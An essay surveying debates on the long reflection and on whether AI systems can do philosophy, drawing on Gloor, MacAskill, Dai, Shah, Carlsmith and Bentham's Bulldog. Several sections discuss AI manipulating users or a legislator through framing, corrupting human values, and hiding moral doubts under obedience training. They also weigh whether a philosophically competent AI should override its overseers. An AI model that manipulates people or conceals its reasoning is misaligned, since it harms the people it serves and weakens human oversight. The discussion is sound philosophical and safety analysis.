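In a 2018 essay quoted by MichaelA, Gloor rejects the argument that our descendants could reflect and decide not to settle space, so preventing extinction is a safe bet even if most of the future's potential is bad. Gloor says this assumes that wise and compassionate people will be in charge, but if they are, most of the bad futures have already been averted. In the worst futures, things go wrong by accident or the wrong people take control, and nobody uses the option to hold back.

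Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 20 percent chance that careful people will control the future and an 80 percent chance that careless people will. Suppose also that the careless people would cause vast suffering half the time. Humanity's survival then carries a 40 percent chance of vast suffering, and the careful people's freedom to leave the galaxies alone does not reduce that chance.

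Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, because our descendants will know more than we do. They might discover, for example, that doing nothing allows more suffering than they had thought. But he thinks this reason is too weak to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who sees only a small chance that the moral views favouring a large future are right.

His objection counts against extending humanity's lifespan in the hope that wisdom will follow, but not against a reflection that careful people actually carry out. It also gives people who want such a reflection a reason to work on who will be in control when the time comes. Preventing a dictatorship adds more to the value of having options than keeping a few more galaxies within reach.

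### Viatopia and other less demanding versions

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, in which a society can steer towards a very good future before anyone knows what that future is. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares this society to lost travellers who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arise at once.

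MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might have includes wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It also includes a wide range of possible futures and public debate in which better arguments win over time. Viatopia drops the worldwide halt and so avoids much of Hanson's objection. But a society can't arrange for better arguments to win unless someone can tell which arguments are better, so it still needs some of the philosophical competence the reflection was meant to provide.

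The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt avoids the phrase "long reflection" because he isn't sure that reflection would be a distinct phase. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes his suggestion that people might go on reflecting far into the future and take up new questions as they arise. Nobody would then have to declare the reflection over. This works for questions that can wait, but the first settlers of a galaxy would have to answer others before they left.

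Dai asks for more than the original proposal in one respect, because he thinks humans are too flawed to build very powerful technology yet. People would have to correct those flaws before building advanced AI, whereas MacAskill expected them to reflect with its help. Dai's order would protect people from AI systems that exploit their weaknesses, but it would require them to stop much sooner and without help from advanced AI.

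In *For A Deep Reflection*, the most recent version of this proposal, Matthew Adelstein agrees with Ord that people should reflect before they spread across the universe, but he considers it unrealistic to freeze progress for 1,000 years. He expects AI systems to do more useful thinking in a few years than humans could do in a millennium. He argues that if people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

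Adelstein responds to people who doubt that more reflection would help by arguing that we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount. Anyone who doesn't think we should reflect more should therefore probably think we should reflect less, which sounds absurd. But a critic could accept that some extra reflection would help and still doubt that it would help enough to justify the delay, or that the reflection we actually got would be any good.

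A three-year reflection would avoid many of the earlier objections. It could be worthwhile even for someone who discounts the future at 2 percent a year, if it raised the chance of a great future by one percentage point. Governments could keep an agreement for three years without becoming a permanent world government, and few people would have to give up anything for the sake of distant generations. But the reflection would depend almost entirely on the AI systems, because humans could follow only a small part of a thousand years' worth of argument in that time.

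## Leaving the questions to AI systems

If AI systems could do a thousand years of moral thinking in three years, people may have little reason to struggle with the hardest questions now. Bostrom makes this point in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He treats a discovery as getting an answer earlier than people would otherwise have had it. Suppose a philosopher works out in 2030 whether being designed to want to serve amounts to consent, and a superintelligent system would have worked it out in 2050. Her work gives humanity the answer 20 years earlier. This matters little if nobody needs the answer before 2050, but a great deal if a government has to rule on digital servants in 2035.

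Bostrom advises leaving timeless questions to more capable successors. In *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter containing this advice, one participant disagreed completely. This reader thought that the hardest problems in the book were philosophical ones about what "value" means, and that an ideal world dictator would slow down science until philosophy caught up. Bostrom and this reader may disagree mainly about which questions are urgent. People can wait to learn whether numbers exist independently of minds, but if companies are about to make a billion digital minds, people need to know beforehand whether such minds suffer.

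### Shah's case for corrigible assistants

In comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Rohin Shah defended a practical version of Bostrom's advice. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI. Overseers who cared about getting philosophy right could use it to answer the questions later. They could even ask it to help them solve metaphilosophy, which should be easier with a capable assistant.

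Dai had argued that AI systems that were poor at philosophy couldn't help much with a philosophical problem. Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI systems whatever people do first, its difficulty is no reason to work on it now. If the systems will fail only because people haven't worked on it first, Shah thought Dai needed to explain why, and saw no argument for it.

An assistant could be useful even if it had no philosophical views. For example, it could map every position on the ownership of digital servants, with the objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on. A human philosopher can fill in only a small part of such a map in a lifetime. But the map would soon become too large for anyone to read, and choosing which parts to explore takes philosophical judgement. People who have read the same arguments also reach different conclusions, so the government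 might not know what to do even with a perfect map.

### Whether philosophy would fall further behind

Dai feared that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah pointed out that technology could advance faster than philosophy without AI making the problem worse, so the relevant question is whether AI widens the gap.

Suppose a question would take philosophers 200 years to answer without AI. The table shows how much new technology people would have to handle before getting the answer, measured in years of progress at today's speed.

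| Technology speeds up by | Philosophy speeds up by | Wait for the answer | New technology in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 (no change) | 200 years | 200 years' worth |
| 10 | 10 | 20 years | 200 years' worth |
| 10 | 2 | 100 years | 1,000 years' worth |
| 10 | 20 | 10 years | 100 years' worth |

Dai expected something like the third row. Developers can do a lot to improve AI at science and engineering because experiments reveal its mistakes. Dai also guessed that there were at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones for AI to learn from. Companies pay more for technical ability too, so developers might neglect philosophy.

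Shah's guess was closer to the second row, or perhaps the fourth. He expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because developers would produce them in a way similar to how evolution produced us. He also thought that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so philosophy may have more room for improvement than technology does. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

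Dai accepted that AI systems might acquire philosophical ability as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. But he asked what people would do if the systems reached human level in everything except philosophy. And even if the systems seemed to help, people who didn't understand philosophical reasoning couldn't tell real help from confident but misguided advice. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument for Dai's position.

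Training a system to imitate philosophers would not remove the doubt because, as Dai points out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, their writings don't show how they come up with arguments or what changes their minds. Suppose a philosopher gives up a view about animals after nursing a sick dog, then publishes three arguments against that view. A system trained on her paper would learn the arguments, but it would not have the experience that made them convincing to her. It might agree with her about every question she had discussed, then disagree when a new question about digital minds came up.

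Shah ended by admitting that he had no good arguments for his optimism, and he removed it from the newsletter item he was writing about Dai's post. The one piece of evidence he offered was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has created situations that people's values couldn't handle. But he added that if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited them and wouldn't notice.

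### Value corruption

Value corruption is a change in someone's values that she would reject if she understood how it came about. Suppose the owner of a digital servant talks to an AI assistant every evening. The company that sells the servants may have designed the assistant to make her comfortable with owning one, or the assistant may have learned that she is happier when it agrees with her. After a year she no longer worries about owning the servant, and she would be horrified to learn why.

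A corrigible system wouldn't necessarily protect her, because it follows her wishes, and those have changed. If she tells it to stop bringing up the servant's welfare, it will obey.

Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption of human values but thought it was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. Dai wanted technical work as well. If people understood philosophical reasoning well enough, an AI system could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Alternatively, a system could take its goals from idealised or simulated humans in a protected environment. Once it was powerful enough, it could try to undo any damage to its user's values, perhaps by persuading her to return to them, though to her this might look like another attempt at manipulation.

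Shah was more hopeful about accidental corruption. Many people already worry about it, so careful overseers would tell their systems to avoid it, and he thought the systems would probably succeed. Dai doubted that careful overseers would be in charge. Competition pushes companies to build systems that obey their customers, many of whom aren't careful. If the overseers kept control instead, they would have enormous power, which could corrupt them too. Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers, but he agreed that this was a problem.

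Dai also pointed out that an AI system may need to ask its user about things it is unsure of, and that the questions themselves could corrupt her. Shah answered that the same questions would presumably corrupt her if she thought of them herself. But a person happens upon only a few ways of putting a question, whereas an AI system could test a million on a simulation of her and choose the one that gets the answer it expects to be rewarded for.

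Shah's other, better answer was that the system could hold back the risky questions until it had helped its overseer develop a theory of value corruption. But such a theory would have to distinguish improvements in values from damage to them, so people would need a large part of metaphilosophy before they could safely rely on the system for the rest.

### What Carlsmith thinks can wait

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith takes a position between Shah's and Dai's. He works at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He agrees with Dai that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, moral status, decision theory and metaethics. But he denies that people need the answers now, or need to be confident now about how they would find them. He says they have to take the next few steps well without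 knowing the whole path, and that this has always been humanity's situation.

Carlsmith thinks the demand for answers in advance comes partly from imagining the wrong kind of AI. If people were going to hand the universe to a system that would pursue its own values as hard as possible, those values would have to be almost exactly right. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the previous essay, he argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. A system that checks its own statements for honesty can work with a less exact concept of honesty than one that tries to make the world as honest as it can, because extreme efforts tend to find cases where the concept fails.

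People don't need a sophisticated theory to see that an AI system shouldn't do the most dangerous things, such as killing everyone, lying about its motives or copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. When a well-behaved system faces a hard philosophical question, it can often ask humans. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time without ruining the future. Carlsmith's examples of such questions range from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person.

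He adds that borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. If you value life, there may be no answer to whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, and even if it is, it may lack most of what you value in living things. This argument is reasonable for the pattern but risky for digital servants. A servant may be a borderline case of a person because it runs on a chip and its makers chose its desires, but neither fact would make its pain less bad.

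Carlsmith therefore accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one, at least as a claim about what people must do now. On the middle claim, he agrees that wrong answers about space settlement or world government could be catastrophic if locked in, but he hopes people can put off those decisions until they have better AI systems to help them.

### Human-like philosophy

The systems would still have to reason well about unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith asks for AI that does "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy of the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because some questions may have no correct answer. For example, there could be several ways to extend our present moral views to the question of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, and no fact about the world that makes one of them right. People might still care a lot that an AI system extends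 their views the way they would, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

Teaching an AI system to reason about moral and philosophical questions may be less like teaching it mathematics than like raising a child in a particular culture. Different people might also endorse different ways of reasoning. Carlsmith compares the question of whose way of reasoning a system should follow to the question of whose values it should follow, and leaves both open.

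He distinguishes between a system's capability to do human-like philosophy and its disposition to do it. He expects very advanced systems to have the capability, since a superintelligence could predict how humans would extend their concepts. But such a system might not reason that way itself, just as a con artist can predict what an honest person would say without being honest. He therefore worries more about disposition, though he would like systems to have the capability early enough to use it in safety research.

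Disposition is hard to train because nobody can reliably grade the answers. He suspects the problem is even worse in ethics than in forecasting, where people can at least grade earlier predictions.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's reasoning has to match human reasoning perfectly. Two honest people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and still behave honestly whenever it matters. But he concedes that philosophy matters most in difficult cases, where small differences between concepts are most likely to lead to different behaviour.

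He thinks developers can start work now. They could collect real-time examples of people applying a principle to a new situation, which may be more useful than academic papers. They could have top philosophers judge AI systems' reasoning, and use other AI systems to help humans judge work they couldn't assess alone, an approach called scalable oversight. They could also let a system reflect on its values in a contained setting to see what it concludes, and develop tools for inspecting how it reached those conclusions.

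### Why manipulation can't wait

Carlsmith suggests that people first build AI systems that don't go rogue, and then use them to work out how to build systems they can trust with delicate philosophical questions. His main exception is manipulation. Any system capable enough to help with this work may also be able to manipulate the people it is helping, so it needs an adequate grasp of manipulation from the start. He thinks humans would regard systematic manipulation by AI as a catastrophe.

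Our own understanding of manipulation isn't good enough for AI systems to copy. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but an emotional speech may or may not be. Uncertainty about such cases does limited damage among humans because people can't predict each other's responses very well. An advanced AI system might predict our responses far better than a parent can predict a child's.

Suppose such a system is briefing a legislator who must vote on the legal status of digital servants. It predicts that she will vote to treat them as property if it starts with a servant's cheerful account of its day, and to free them if it starts with the documents in which engineers specified that cheerfulness. Both briefings contain the same true statements. Asking her which order she prefers doesn't solve the problem, because the system can also predict how its description of the choice will affect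 her answer. Refusing to brief her would leave her with whatever she had last heard from the company that makes the servants.

Carlsmith adds that a system might be unable to ask because the situation is too complicated to explain to a human, or because there is no time.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* extends the problem to nearly every plan for helpful AI. People often want AI systems to be obedient or to help users get what they want. But what users want can change, and it is very hard to state a principled difference between changing it through good advice and through manipulation. Shah's corrigible assistant would face this problem in every conversation about values.

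The legislator could partly protect herself without a theory. She could hear briefings from rival companies' systems, ask for the same facts in several orders, and vote for a law that expires after five years. Courts use similar precautions against clever lawyers. The legislator's precautions would help most if the systems had different aims. If the same kind of feedback had taught them all that people like to feel their choices are harmless, they would all give her the same comforting message.

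### Dai's reply to Carlsmith

Dai welcomed the attention to the subject but commented under Carlsmith's essay that it understated the difficulties. Human examples and judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Scalable oversight had been underwhelming so far, at least judging by public reports. A system might also appear philosophically competent while lacking something important.

He also thought that human judgement wouldn't be a safe target for superhuman optimisation. For example, suppose a system produces 1,000 arguments, and graders who can't tell quality from superficial appeal score each one on the sum of the two. If quality and appeal are independent and vary equally, the highest-scoring argument will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in both. If appeal varies three times as much as quality, it will on average be only about 1 standard deviation above the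 mean in quality, but about 3 in appeal. The search still finds better arguments, but graders will think they are far better than they are.

Dai's last objection was that much human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so widely. If developers train AI systems in their own philosophical tradition, they impose it on everyone else without consent. Reproducing the whole range of human traditions, or some compromise between them, would also reproduce the mistakes. He found neither option acceptable. Carlsmith's standard of what humans would endorse on reflection is meant to filter out the mistakes, but someone still has to decide what counts as reflection.

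Dai worried most that people would discover a failure too late. If AI systems were better than humans at most things but worse at philosophy, he thought it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw a slim chance that the systems would realise they were bad at philosophy, understand the implications, and support a pause themselves. He expected them to lack this strategic understanding too, though he thought it might be somewhat easier to fix.

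### Whether an obedient system can be a good philosopher

Shah and Carlsmith both want AI systems that do what people ask and also help them with philosophy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that these aims may conflict. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. If moral realism is true, an AI system might be obliged to do what is right even when humans want something else. If each mind's real values are the ones it would reach by reflection, the system's real values may differ from ours. A system that takes these possibilities seriously can't be certain that it should do what humans want.

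Training that rewards such certainty could therefore damage the system's reasoning. The system might adopt an extreme form of anti-realism because that fits best with obedience. It might discuss moral uncertainty fluently but never apply it to itself, or it might have doubts and hide them. Corrigibility raises a related problem, because a system that was better at philosophy than its overseers would have to accept corrections it could see were wrong. Dai had only recently thought of this argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

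Uncertainty doesn't have to lead to disobedience. A judge can doubt that a law is just and still apply it, because she thinks society works better when judges don't follow their private opinions. An AI system unsure of its own moral judgement would have a similar reason to accept correction. This answers part of Dai's worry, but not the part about training, because a system could learn to give the judge's answer without reasoning its way to it.

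A commenter suggested dividing the work among different AI systems. Some would do philosophical research without regarding themselves as agents who have to act on the results. Others would use that research to plan on behalf of people, and a third group would be simple tools not meant to do philosophy. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict would reappear. It might do so in the planning systems, which would need enough philosophical judgement to tell which research to trust.

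### A 60 percent chance in principle

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, is the most detailed case for optimism. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and he is more confident that AI systems would at least get closer to the right answers than humans. The 60 percent estimate covers only whether this is possible, not whether anyone will do it in time. If people had a 50 percent chance of succeeding before making irreversible decisions, assuming success is possible, the overall chance would be 30 percent.

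He argues in part that people already know things they can't verify. You know that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false memories in place, and that no leprechaun made soup in your bedroom and vanished two minutes before you came in. Evolution made our ancestors intelligent, and philosophical knowledge like this came as a by-product. People will be trying to make AI systems philosophically competent, so he expects them to do better than evolution did by accident.

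These examples are more convincing about knowledge in general than about ethics. A person who rejects the leprechaun applies the same preference for simple explanations that works in science. No similarly simple principle supports a view about contented servants, and if evolutionary debunking arguments succeed, the by-product in ethics may be systematically mistaken views. Dale and Saad argue that these arguments limit what could count as a solution to the problem of giving AI systems the right values. Bentham's Bulldog expects systems trained on human writing to pick up many human intuitions, and they could pick up the distorted ones too.

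He also considers whether a system would have to be conscious to understand consciousness, or to feel pain to see that pain is bad. If so, he says, people should build conscious systems and have them do the moral thinking. But they would first have to know which systems were conscious, which is one of the questions they wanted help with. They would also have to decide whether they could switch those systems off afterwards.

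### Competence by default

In the easiest case, philosophical competence comes with general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this might or might not happen. The habits that make a system accurate about physics and economics might also make it accurate about ethics. Or careful reasoning might only make its beliefs consistent, so a system with wrong starting points would end up with consistent but wrong beliefs.

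An AI system's success on questions whose answers people can check is poor evidence that it will answer philosophical questions well. If a system reasons badly about engineering, its bridges will fall down, and its developers will notice and correct it. If it undervalues digital minds, its bridges will be just as good, so they won't reveal the mistake. General intelligence would help more with philosophical questions that depend on logic or neglected facts than with those that depend on which intuitions to trust.

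Bentham's Bulldog imagines future versions of today's AI systems that are sharper than the best human philosophers but have no new way of settling disputes. He regards this as a lower bound on how good AI philosophy could get. Such systems would be useful as level-headed advisors, but he thinks most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost, because they would disagree much as human philosophers do.

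### A ladder of judges

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many students can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, argued better than they could. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to use this ability repeatedly:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train a system that reasons slightly better than the graders.
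2. That system grades the next generation.
3. Each new generation grades its successor, for as long as graders can recognise work better than their own.

If each generation of AI systems were 20 percent better than the last, the tenth would be about six times as good as the humans who started the process. But if each round also carried a 10 percent chance of choosing a system that only sounded better, and later generations never found the mistake, the chance of completing ten rounds without such a mistake would be about 35 percent.

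Graders are supposed to reward skill whatever conclusion the system reaches, but they may find this difficult. A philosopher who thinks owning a servant is monstrous will probably notice more flaws in an argument for it. Bentham's Bulldog allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. In 1700, many educated people would have said the same of the answer that every slave should be freed. On Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and Moorhouse discussed the danger that people would reject systems whose moral conclusions seemed weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Moorhouse also doubted that systems can judge their successors as well as the plan requires.

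At no point does anyone check the ladder against the truth. Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders and trusting the results they agree on. Agreement would be good evidence only if the ladders started with very different graders and training data. He also admits that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the ladders would never converge.

### Shulman's plan

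Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, uses questions with known answers to choose among ways of reasoning. Developers would train many superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to general principles, and a third to simplicity. Developers would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones about ethics and trust their answers.

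This avoids a weakness of the ladder, because a system can't pass the test by sounding impressive. How much it helps depends on the correlation between accuracy on checkable questions and accuracy on moral ones. Suppose developers test 100 constitutions and choose the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. On moral questions, it should be about 2 standard deviations above average if the correlation is 0.8, but only a quarter of a standard deviation above if the correlation is 0.1. Nobody can measure this correlation without knowing the answers to the moral questions.

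An AI constitution's success on testable questions may be a poor guide to whether it is right about ethics. Suppose two constitutions differ only in whether they trust the feeling that it is wrong to own a contented servant. AI systems following them will do equally well at predicting rainfall and proving theorems, so those tests can't show which constitution is better. Testing is good at eliminating general faults, such as overconfidence or ignoring evidence, but it may leave many constitutions that share all the tested virtues and disagree about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which reasoning alone wouldn't supply. He would then mix the views of the best constitutions, so that one system's peculiarities couldn't ruin the outcome.

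Developers could make the test more relevant by including old philosophical disputes that later evidence settled. For example, they could train systems only on texts from before 1900 and ask them about the nature of space and time. This would test reasoning about questions that seemed philosophical at the time, but it would still favour questions that evidence can settle, which may be unlike the ones that remain open.

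People might not trust even an AI system that deserved it. One reader of the post by Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence will tell us moral realism is false, and that realist philosophers will refuse to believe it. They might be right to refuse if the system had shown its intelligence only on other subjects.

### Judging the systems that exist

Bentham's Bulldog rates current AI models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one person's informal impression, but if it is accurate, it supports Shah's view, because it suggests that AI models have gained some philosophical skill along with other abilities, without anyone having solved metaphilosophy. However, graders mark undergraduates on clarity, relevance and knowledge of the standard objections, and a system could do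 well on all of these without tending to reach true conclusions.

Researchers can test for some faults without knowing the right answers. They could give a system the cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers, and see whether its verdicts change when the cases are reordered or when deaths are described as lives not saved. To look for the damage Dai fears, they could ask the system whether it is certain that another AI system should obey its makers, and then whether it is certain that it should obey its own. A company could also have the system argue with volunteers for a randomly chosen side of a dispute, and measure whether it persuades them less often when it has the weaker case. This last test, though, would need disputes with known answers, so that the experimenters could tell which case was weaker.

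A system that failed these tests wouldn't be fit to advise a government about digital servants, but passing them would show only that a system is consistent and fairly resistant to irrelevant influences. A careful slaveholder might have had both qualities and still been wrong about slavery.
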